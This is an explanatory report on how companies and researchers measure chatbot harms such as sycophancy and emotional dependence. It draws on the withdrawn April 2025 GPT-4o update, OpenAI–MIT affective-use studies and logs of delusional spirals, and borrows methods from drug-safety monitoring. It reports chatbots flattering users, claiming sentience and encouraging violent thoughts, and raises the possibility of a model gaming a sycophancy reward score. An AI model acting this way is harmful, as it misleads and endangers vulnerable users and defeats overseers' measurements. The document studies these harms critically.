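New models also write differently from old ones. A classifier trained to recognise flattery in one model's phrasing may miss it in another's, making flattery appear to fall when it hasn't. The safest check is for people to label a fresh sample from each period, although this means reading users' conversations.

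### Giving both models the same users

Another way to separate the model's effect from that of its users is to give old conversations to a new model. Anthropic has done this with conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, asking newer versions to continue them midway. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. The users' messages were the same for every model, so a different mix of users cannot explain the gap. However, Anthropic points out that the test measures whether a model can recover from an earlier model's mistakes. It does not show how often the new model would go wrong in conversations it handled from the start.

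An A/B test can separate the effect of a new model from a change in who is using it. The company randomly assigns some users to the old model and others to the new one over the same period. The two groups will start out about equal in loneliness, willingness to confide and choice of subject, as well as in traits nobody has thought to record. If their conversations later diverge, the model caused the difference.

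OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy both in early A/B tests and on a fixed set of test messages. In the A/B tests, the share of sycophantic responses among free users was 69% lower with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o. Among paid users, it was 75% lower. On the fixed messages, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, so the two methods roughly agree.

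This is much better evidence that the model changed than any before-and-after comparison could be, but OpenAI calls the live measurement preliminary and does not give the original rate. It also trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward. If the live measurement relied on a similar score, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well without becoming less sycophantic.

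Random assignment also can't help explain the rise in Claude's feedback data, because nobody can retroactively assign the users of May 2025 to a model. It works only while both models are in service, which is rarely long enough to observe a habit that takes a year to form.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

With rare markers, chance alone can produce a sizeable difference between two samples. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, an analyst needs roughly this many conversations in each period:

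n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

For a 10% relative rise in severe reality distortion potential, p₁ is 0.076% and p₂ is 0.0836%. The formula gives about 2.2 million conversations per period. The number falls quickly if the marker is more common or the change is larger:

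| Starting rate | Rise to detect | Conversations per period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.076% | 10% | 2.2 million |
| 0.076% | 50% | 103,000 |
| 0.076% | 100% | 31,000 |
| 0.48% | 10% | 342,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 31,000 |

Two samples of 1.5 million conversations each, the size of the December sample, could reliably detect a rise of about 12% from a rate of 0.076%. Two samples the size of one month of the feedback data could reliably detect only a rise of about 80% from that rate, though they could easily detect a 10% rise in a marker that starts at 5%. The same relative change is easier to detect in a more common marker, which is one reason to track moderate cases as well as severe ones, even though the severe ones matter more.

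The formula assumes that every conversation comes from a different person. If each user contributes m conversations, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where ρ measures how much more alike two conversations by one user are than two by different users. With five conversations per user and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and 2.2 million becomes about 3 million. Keeping one conversation per user avoids the problem, but it also discards the repeated use in which some harms build up.

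The formula also assumes a perfect classifier. With the hypothetical classifier from the previous section (90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity), most flags are false positives, so a 10% rise in true cases raises the flagged share by only about 4%. Detecting that increase takes about 5.8 million conversations per period.

A large sample doesn't correct for a changing mix of users. With millions of conversations, even a trivial shift in topics will be statistically significant.

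### Why frequent checking raises false alarms

Companies check their data continually, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests each month's rate against a fixed target at a 5% false-alarm level, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

False positives also become more likely when an analyst retests the same comparison as data accumulate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measures this in a simulated survey in which respondents chose at random, so there was no real effect. The researchers ran an ordinary significance test after the first 100 respondents and again after every ten more, up to 2,500. The test reported a false effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations, compared with the intended 5%.

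Sequential tests fix this by raising the standard of evidence so that it holds at every look. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) develops measures of significance that remain correct whenever the user decides to stop, even if they stop because the result looks interesting. A simple version of a sequential test keeps a running score. For each new conversation, the analyst multiplies the score by

(probability of this observation if the rate has risen) / (probability if it has not)

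The score starts at 1. If the rate has not risen, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An analyst who raises the alarm only at 20 can therefore check the score after every conversation and keep the overall chance of a false alarm within that limit.

When the score is set up to detect a doubling from 0.076%, each conversation with the marker doubles it, and each one without the marker reduces it by about 0.08%. If nothing has changed, about 8 of the first 10,000 conversations should have the marker, which would leave the score at about 0.13. Fifteen cases would bring it to 16, and sixteen to 33, which is enough for an alarm. An ordinary one-sided test, carried out once at that point, would need only 13 cases. The score requires three more because it can be checked at any time.

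*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of these methods that Adobe already offers to companies testing changes to their websites. People who monitor medicines also use sequential tests.

A sequential test for one marker does not correct for watching many markers at once. Testing all seven of Sharma and colleagues' markers and amplifying factors in each of their 20 subjects would take 140 tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, about seven would give false alarms even if nothing had changed.

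### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a model that became worse while its measurements looked good is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of it within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second covers the training and the tests.

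The update included the reward based on users' ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI writes that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The small trial before launch was an A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that the comparison was biased, and users probably did like the new model. But the test was designed to find out whether users approved of the model, and it did not measure whether the model flattered them.

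Accounts differ on how clearly staff saw the problem. According to OpenAI, its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that the model had won the A/B tests because people came back more often. In both accounts, management let the user metrics outweigh the staff's doubts.

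The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had meanwhile been complaining in public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication and was told "I am so proud of you". In its first account, OpenAI thanks the people who spoke up. Neither account gives a figure for any marker that revealed the problem.

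OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. The GPT-5 comparison three months later suggests that OpenAI learned at least one lesson, because it measured sycophancy directly in the A/B test instead of relying on approval.

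The version that OpenAI restored may not have been a good baseline, since The Decoder reported that it had its own problems with sycophancy. An A/B test shows only how two models differ, so it misses any fault they share. Similarly, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found in its user studies that people's perceptions of an unmodified chatbot did not differ significantly from their perceptions of versions designed to be sycophantic. One possible reason the paper gives is that the unmodified chatbot was already quite sycophantic.

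### When approval points the wrong way

Claude's feedback data suggest that approval ratings were misleading for Claude as well as GPT-4o. Across the whole period, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues found a higher share in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this was consistent across all three kinds and across subjects.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was above average for distorted beliefs, but well below average where people had acted or made moral judgments in ways they later blamed on Claude. The classifiers for the latter cases often require regret, so low ratings are almost built into the definition.

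The comparison is limited because each rating may reflect the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid answer. The researchers also checked whether subjects were more popular in the months when their rates of disempowerment potential were higher. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But any two quantities that change steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, positively if they move in the same direction and negatively if they don't. These correlations may reflect little more than mental health conversations becoming more common, and software conversations less common, while the markers increased.

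Experiments fill part of the gap by giving people alternatives. In one study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people rated an objective chatbot 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect on a five-point scale than the unmodified and sycophantic versions.

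User approval matters for more than monitoring because developers also train models on it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and serves as a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. This is less worrying than the raw thumbs data, but it also suggests that training with such a preference model won't correct the problem.

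Some of these preferences seem reasonable. In one example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to just decide what to do next. The preference model gave a much higher score to a firm instruction to stop and eat than to a reply that gave the same advice but left the decision to the user. Many people would share that preference. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users may sometimes want to defer, so high approval of a conversation with disempowerment potential is not in itself evidence of harm.

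A fall in satisfaction is worth investigating, since people click thumbs-down when code fails or when they regret a message that Claude wrote for them. A rise is ambiguous, because it can come from better answers or from more flattering ones. Between October 2024 and November 2025, approval of Claude rose by about eight percentage points while the markers of disempowerment became more common, so an analyst who watched only the ratings would have recorded an improvement.

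## Linking conversations to people's well-being

A chatbot's approval ratings can rise while it gets worse for its users, so analysts need another measure of users' well-being. One way is to ask users how they are doing and match their answers to their conversations. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried this in two studies released in March 2025. Both concern affective use, meaning use marked by emotional content, such as seeking support from a chatbot, showing it affection or depending on it. The first study analysed how people were already using ChatGPT. The second was a trial that randomly assigned each participant to a version of the chatbot.

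### Classifiers for emotional cues

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers in two levels. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. Twenty narrow ones check for particular cues. Twelve of these concern the user's messages, such as whether the user seeks comfort or prefers the chatbot to human company. Six concern the chatbot's messages, such as whether it calls the user by a pet name or claims to be sentient. Two concern an exchange between them, such as one agreeing to be the other's girlfriend.

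A narrow classifier runs on a conversation only if a related broad one has returned yes, and otherwise its result is recorded as no. This saves a great deal of computation, because most conversations have little emotional content, but the broad classifiers' misses carry over to the narrow ones. If the broad classifiers missed a fifth of the conversations in which the chatbot used a pet name, the pet-name classifier could find at most 80% of them, however accurate it was.

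Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but did not report sensitivity or specificity. They acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes and ask readers to treat the results as descriptions of general patterns, not of individual conversations. They also recognise the length bias described earlier. When they corrected for it in the trial data, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

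### Heavy users of voice mode

The platform study looked at Advanced Voice Mode, a feature that lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. The researchers expected speech to encourage affective use more than typing does. They compared a cohort of power users with a control cohort, which was a random sample of everyone who used the mode. Anyone who ranked, on any day, among the top 1,000 users by messages sent in this mode joined the power users and stayed in that cohort until the study ended.

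Automated classifiers labeled the transcripts, and no person read them. Only the labels were kept. OpenAI tied them to an internal user identifier, so the researchers could follow one person across many conversations.

Published figures for the size of the analysis differ. The paper gives over 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million classifications, each of which is one classifier's answer. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which announced both studies, gives nearly 40 million "interactions" without defining the word. These may be classifications, rounded up, or messages, which would average about 13 per conversation. Either way, the analysis covered about 3 million conversations, and none of these figures is a number of people.

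Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did, and some more than twice as often, including the one for pet names. Phang and colleagues looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, most of these users triggered them rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth of users, the emotional cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

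A simple case shows how much such a group can contribute. Suppose 2% of users show a marker in half their conversations, the other 98% show it in 1% of theirs, and everyone has the same number of conversations. The overall rate is then

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.98%

and the 2% account for half of it.

The group is also a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. At 1,000 people a day, no more than about 90,000 could have entered the cohort in three months, or 0.02% of the 400 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Even if all of them had been harmed, the weekly rate of harm among all users would have risen by only about 0.02 percentage points. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend studying the heaviest users separately. That seems right, although people can also come to depend on a chatbot without using it that much.

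### What the survey adds

In mid-November 2024 OpenAI showed both cohorts a pop-up survey with 11 questions. It received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of either saw ChatGPT as a friend. Power users were slightly more likely to call it a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect distress if its voice or personality changed.

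The researchers then compared the survey answers with the classifier labels, but only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the narrow ones for affection, seeking support and treating the chatbot as human. This is evidence that the labels pick up something users would recognise in themselves.

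The survey is much weaker evidence about well-being, which it hardly measured. Ten of the 11 questions were about how people saw or used ChatGPT. The remaining question was whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people, and people may be wrong about what caused such a change. Someone can also consider a chatbot a friend and still be doing well.

Phang and colleagues point out that the people who answered the survey may have differed from those who closed the pop-up. They add that the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only in the mobile app. People who used only the app therefore could not answer.

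### Three months of follow-up

To see how people changed, the researchers worked out the share of each user's conversations that triggered a given classifier on each day. They then fitted a straight line through the daily shares:

share on day d ≈ a + b · d

The slope, b, is positive if the cue becomes more frequent and negative if it becomes less frequent. They calculated it for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the 6,000. Most slopes were flat or slightly negative, but a small group of people had positive slopes.

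The mostly flat or falling slopes are less reassuring than they look, because people entered the cohort on a day of exceptionally heavy use. A man who normally sends 50 messages a day might send 400 on the night his relationship ends. His emotional conversations will probably become less frequent over the following weeks, whatever the chatbot does. Someone who became dependent before joining the cohort might show a flat line at a high level. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting users this way may have biased their results.

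Chance would also produce some rising slopes. If nobody in a group of 3,000 had changed, a two-sided test at the 5% level would still identify about 75 people as rising. Phang and colleagues conclude only that a small group changed, some in each direction, and that they could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the changes.

### The 28-day trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which came from the same two institutions. Participants received a special ChatGPT account and were asked to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and the 981 who finished each earned $100.

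The study randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three daily tasks. About 109 people finished the study in each of the nine combinations. One version was text only. The other two used Advanced Voice Mode, with instructions to be either "delightful, spirited, and captivating" or formal and emotionally distant. One task supplied a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, another supplied an impersonal topic, such as budgeting, and the third let participants choose.

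The researchers registered their questions in advance and measured four outcomes with questionnaires:

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Scale | First measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | Feelings of isolation | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| Socialisation | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | Intense longing, loss of autonomy | 1 to 5 | End of the first week |
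| Problematic use | Signs of addiction to ChatGPT, such as withdrawal | 1 to 5 | End of the first week |

Because the first measurement came late, any dependence that formed in the first week counts as part of a person's starting level. An effect that appeared quickly and then held steady would look like no change.

### What random assignment showed

The trial's findings rest on quite different kinds of evidence, although summaries often present them together:

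| Finding | Evidence behind it |
| --- | --- |
| No significant effect of version or task on any of the four outcomes | Random assignment |
| The engaging voice gave more emotional cues than the neutral one, but users did not clearly give more in return | Random assignment |
| On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less | Before and after, with no comparison group |
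| Voice went with better outcomes in brief use and worse ones in prolonged use | Random assignment, adjusted for time that participants chose |
| People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use | Correlation |
| People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it showed more dependence and problematic use | Correlation |

The first row comes from a revised abstract with a longer title, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The March account gave more prominence to the fourth row, reporting that among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with a voice version were less lonely and less dependent than those with text.

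That comparison loses much of the protection of random assignment, because participants decided how long to talk after learning which version they had. Suppose the text and voice groups each contain 50 lonely people and 50 others, and neither version affects anyone's loneliness. Everyone in the text group talks for 5 minutes a day. In the voice group, the lonely people enjoy the voice version and talk for 20 minutes a day, while the others still talk for 5.

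Among those who talk for 5 minutes, half the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice seems to protect against loneliness. The voice users who talk for 20 minutes are all lonely, so prolonged voice use seems harmful. This is the pattern in the fourth row, yet in the example neither voice nor prolonged use has any effect on loneliness. The example does not prove that the trial's result arose this way, but it is a good reason to prefer the unadjusted comparison.

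Measuring time was also difficult. To treat text and voice alike, the researchers estimated it from the gaps between messages. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the whole gap. Otherwise, they counted 15 seconds. Someone who spent five minutes typing a message about a divorce might have only 15 seconds counted. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can underestimate the time spent on text.

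The randomized trial found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues, and the text version of ChatGPT gave more emotional cues than either voice. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations on the platform, however, most classifiers had fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. An analyst with only the platform data could easily have mistaken this preference for an effect of voice itself.

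### How small an effect the trial could miss

Finding no significant effect does not mean that there was none. Each of the three versions had about 327 finishers. With an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, the smallest difference that a simple comparison of two such groups can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) · √(2/327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

Comparing two single combinations of version and task, with 109 people each, can reliably detect a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations or more. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. Adjusting for people's starting scores lowers this threshold somewhat, while testing many differences at once raises it.

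Such a trial would probably miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which would hardly be noticeable in one person but could matter across a whole population. If loneliness follows a bell curve and 5% of people are above some worrying level, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to about 6.1%. Among 400 million weekly users, that is about 4.5 million more people.

The trial therefore provides good evidence against large average differences between these versions over a month, but little evidence about small differences, which aggregate usage analysis is supposed to catch.

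### Why heavy use does not show which came first

The correlation between time and poor outcomes attracted the most attention and is fairly consistent. The heaviest-using tenths of participants had significant falls in socialisation and rises in dependence. The correlation between total time and change in socialisation was −0.217, so differences in time account for about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

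The association could have arisen in several ways. Long conversations might replace evenings with friends, or people whose social lives are already shrinking might turn to a chatbot. Something else might also cause both the long conversations and the shrinking social lives. This is called confounding, and it can produce a strong association by itself.

Imagine 1,000 people, 200 of whom go through a breakup during the month. A breakup raises the chance of heavy chatbot use from 5% to 30% and the chance of becoming lonelier from 10% to 50%. The chatbot itself has no effect on loneliness.

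| Group | People | Became lonelier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users with a breakup | 60 | 30 |
| Heavy users without one | 40 | 4 |
| Other users with a breakup | 140 | 70 |
| Other users without one | 760 | 76 |

Of the 100 heavy users, 34% became lonelier, compared with 16% of the others. The headline "Heavy users twice as likely to become lonelier" would be accurate but would probably mislead readers.

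The trial does not fit one simple version of this explanation, that heavy users merely started out less social. If that were the reason, allowing for people's starting scores should weaken the association. Phang and colleagues do report that people who started with less social contact used ChatGPT more (the correlation between starting socialisation and time was −0.09). But those people also tended to become slightly more social over the month (the correlation between starting level and change was −0.069).

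This last result partly reflects regression to the mean. People who score unusually low on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing has changed in their lives. The three correlations can be combined to estimate the association among people who started at the same level:

(−0.217 − (−0.09)(−0.069)) / √((1 − 0.09²)(1 − 0.069²)) ≈ −0.225

The association therefore becomes slightly stronger. This is consistent with the regression in the full trial report, where longer use still predicted less socialising after adjusting for people's starting levels.

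However, starting scores don't capture events later in the month, such as a relationship ending in week two. Such events are at least as plausible a cause of the decline as ChatGPT, and the trial can't distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI also warns that the links with daily use are not causal.

To find out whether heavy use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use a chatbot. They could not reasonably force anyone to talk to one for hours a day, but they could ask a random half of willing heavy users to cut down, perhaps for a payment. If that group used ChatGPT 20 minutes less per day and ended the month less lonely than the rest, the reduction in use would be the most likely reason.

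OpenAI already randomly assigns some users to different models to compare them. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so they recruited paid volunteers instead of testing ordinary users. A company could respect this principle by inviting people in its ordinary comparisons to answer a few questions about loneliness every month. Those who agreed would provide evidence about well-being under natural use.

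### Weaknesses of the two studies

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare versions of ChatGPT but can't show whether using it at all is good or bad for people. The average participant became less lonely, but this could have happened because of ChatGPT, because people who volunteer while feeling low tend to feel better later, or because a daily questionnaire made them feel that someone was interested in them. Phang and colleagues say they would include a group without a chatbot in a future trial.

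More than 60% of recruits did not finish or did not meet the requirements, which included answering all the main surveys and holding at least ten conversations in the assigned version. The nine groups of finishers were similar in size, and the smallest had 99 people. But different kinds of people could have dropped out of each group, such as lonely people from the neutral voice group and cheerful people from the text group, and the groups would still be similar in size. The results would also leave out anyone who became too distressed to continue.

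The setting was also artificial. Participants had to discuss topics that might not interest them, with a voice they had not chosen, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Phang and colleagues expect that this reduced affective use, which people normally engage in by choice. They add that 28 days may be too short for any meaningful change, and that questionnaires may not reflect how people really feel. Finding no harm over a month is therefore weak evidence about someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year.

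The classifiers also processed only English text, and the announcement describes the participants as US-based. Both studies excluded people who gave their age as under 18, so neither can be used to answer questions about teenagers.

The models in these studies are now old. The platform data come from late 2024, and both reports appeared in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released and withdrew the overly agreeable GPT-4o update. The results don't show how people would have fared with that update or any later model. The methods are less dated, and OpenAI published its classifier instructions, so other researchers can apply them to newer conversations.

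### Mood within a conversation

Anthropic's 2025 study of how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship was less intrusive. It used the mood users expressed over the course of a conversation instead of asking them how they were. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were affective.

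This measure covers everyone in the sample, including people who would ignore a pop-up survey. It might show that conversations about grief tend to end more sadly with a new model than with the old one. But it can't show whether someone who sounds relieved has been harmed. A woman who asks whether her partner is gaslighting her might sound happier after hearing that he is. If she then left a man who had done nothing wrong, the data would still show an improvement.

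Measured mood can also rise during a conversation for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. People often start a conversation when they feel at their worst, and would feel somewhat better half an hour later anyway. They also tend to say thank you at the end, which a classifier may label as happiness. A better mood in the last message therefore doesn't show whether the conversation helped, harmed or had no effect on the person over the following month.

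### Conversations that people donate

Moore and colleagues collected conversation logs from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had caused them psychological harm. Some were recruited through a survey that was open from September 2025 to January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person.

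The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A language model then applied the codes, reading each message together with the three before it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.57 against a sample of 560 of the researchers' own annotations, and the human annotators scored 0.61 against one another. The model was therefore almost as consistent as a person, but people often disagreed about what a message showed.

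Users' messages showed signs of delusional thinking 15.5% of the time. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed markers of sycophancy in more than 80%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

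These logs connect conversations to events outside them. Journalists had investigated some of the cases before referring the people to the researchers, and their reporting supported what was in the logs. The logs can also show that a chatbot failed badly in a particular case. This finding needs no comparison group, because encouraging someone's thoughts of violence is wrong however often it happens elsewhere.

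The percentages are harder to interpret. The researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so the remaining logs would be expected to contain many. The study also can't show how likely a user is to suffer such harm, because there is no total number of users to compare with the 19 cases. Sycophancy in more than 80% of a chatbot's messages might be distinctive of these conversations, or the same chatbot might have flattered all its users. Moore and colleagues say that their codes are not meant to be unique to delusional conversations.

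A comparison group would help. Suppose a chatbot claimed to be sentient in 15 of the 19 logs, and in 20 of 100 logs from people of similar age and habits who had come to no harm. The odds of finding such a claim would then be

(15/4) / (20/80) = 15

times as high among those who were harmed. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study, and it suits rare harms because it does not require following millions of people until a few fall ill.

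Even a ratio of 15 would leave the direction of causation uncertain, as it is in the delusion data that Akpinar and colleagues analysed. Moore and colleagues found that claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, but they write that such messages might promote excessive use or result from it. The logs record the order of events, so a reader can at least check who first raised the idea in each case.

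Donated conversations can also come from people who don't report harm. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes research by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey T. Hancock and colleagues, who surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, and obtained 4,363 conversations from 244 of them. People who chatted more often, disclosed more and had less human company reported lower well-being. This design measures well-being much more directly than OpenAI's pop-up did, and it includes people who were doing fine. But four in five participants did not share their conversations, and people whose conversations were the most embarrassing or troubling may have been the least willing to share them. The association between chatbot use and lower well-being also has the same problem as the trial's association between time and loneliness.

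### Longer studies and other trials

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which change tends to come first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that did this every four months. In each round, 26% to 30% of people reported using chatbots for social purposes. People who felt more isolated in one round tended to use chatbots this way more in the next, and greater use was followed by greater isolation.

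The researchers also asked about breakups, moves and other major events, which addresses the most obvious objection to the trial's correlation. Their results suggest that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other. But a slowly worsening depression could produce much the same results if it led people first to a chatbot and then away from their friends. The study also relied on people's own reports of how much they used chatbots, so it cannot show what in the conversations might have mattered.

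PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* reports that students were more likely to turn to a chatbot when they were lonely or in a bad mood, but those who often used one socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time. Both studies support the idea that lonely people seek out chatbots, but their findings differ on whether frequent social use is followed by more loneliness.

Some trials have found benefits. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a randomly assigned trial of 120 severely lonely students, in which loneliness eased after one, three and five months of using Replika, a companion chatbot. The trial lasted much longer than the OpenAI–MIT trial and studied the people there is most reason to worry about. But it was small, and severely lonely people have more room to improve than most users. A chatbot that helps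 them might do nothing for people who already have friends, or might take up time they would have spent with those friends.

An earlier paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), also found that people who sent more messages over a week had a larger fall in loneliness, the opposite of the pattern in the OpenAI–MIT trial. The evidence was thin. The p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the number of words per message made no significant difference. The analysis was exploratory, and people who found the chatbot comforting may have talked to it more as a result. The conflicting results are another reason not to conclude that heavier use either raises or lowers loneliness.

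Small trials can't settle disagreements of this size. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied the social effects of companion chatbots with 183 participants in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. If the participants had been split into two equal groups, a simple comparison could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.41 standard deviations or more. That threshold is nearly twice the one for comparing the three versions in the OpenAI–MIT trial.

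A trial would need about 1,570 people to finish in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between people with a chatbot and people without one. At the completion rate of the OpenAI–MIT trial, it would have to recruit roughly 8,100 people. Paying $100 to each person who finished would cost about $314,000.

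## How drug-safety monitoring detects signals, and what carries over

Trials of medicines are also too small to reveal every harm. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that pre-approval trials generally include no more than 3,000 people and often leave out the old, the young and people with several illnesses. If a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 of every 10,000 patients, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases.

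Regulators keep collecting evidence after a medicine goes on sale. This work, called pharmacovigilance, has established methods for deciding which suspected harms deserve attention. Some of these methods would work for chatbots, but chatbot companies and drug regulators each have much information that the other lacks.

### From a suspicion to a decision

Suppose a patient's skin begins to blister ten days after she starts a new antibiotic, and her doctor suspects the drug. The doctor, the patient, a carer or the manufacturer can report the case. The report describes the patient, the drug, the dose and dates, the reaction, any other medicines and what happened afterwards. In the United States, the report goes into a database that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long called FAERS and, according to the technology company IntuitionLabs, now calls AEMS.

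Each reaction gets a code from MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, so that reports in different words and languages can count as the same event. The codes are fine-grained, so an analyst who searches only for "acute kidney injury" will miss reports coded as "subacute kidney injury."

Software then screens the database. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* describes the Italian version, which produces a file every one to six months. The file lists each drug-event pair with its number of reports and a measure of whether that number is unusually high. A red cell marks each pair that meets the criteria, and specialists review the file by hand.

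A red cell is only a statistical flag. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "signal" for evidence that someone has judged strong enough to justify investigation. To make that judgement, reviewers check whether the official product information already lists the reaction, then read the individual reports. They consider whether the timing is plausible and whether another illness or medicine could explain the reaction. It also helps to know whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge) and came back when the patient took it again (rechallenge).

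If the concern remains after this review, the regulator can ask for further studies, change the drug's warnings or have it removed from the market. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that the statistics alone rarely support such a decision.

### The two-by-two table

A report database has no record of the people who took a drug and felt fine, so an analyst can't use it to calculate how often the drug causes a reaction. Instead, the analyst asks whether the reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about this drug than of the reports about other drugs. Statisticians call this disproportionality analysis. In this example, the database holds 100,000 reports:

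| | Event of interest | All other events | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug of interest | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20/1,000) / (200/99,000) ≈ 9.9

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead:

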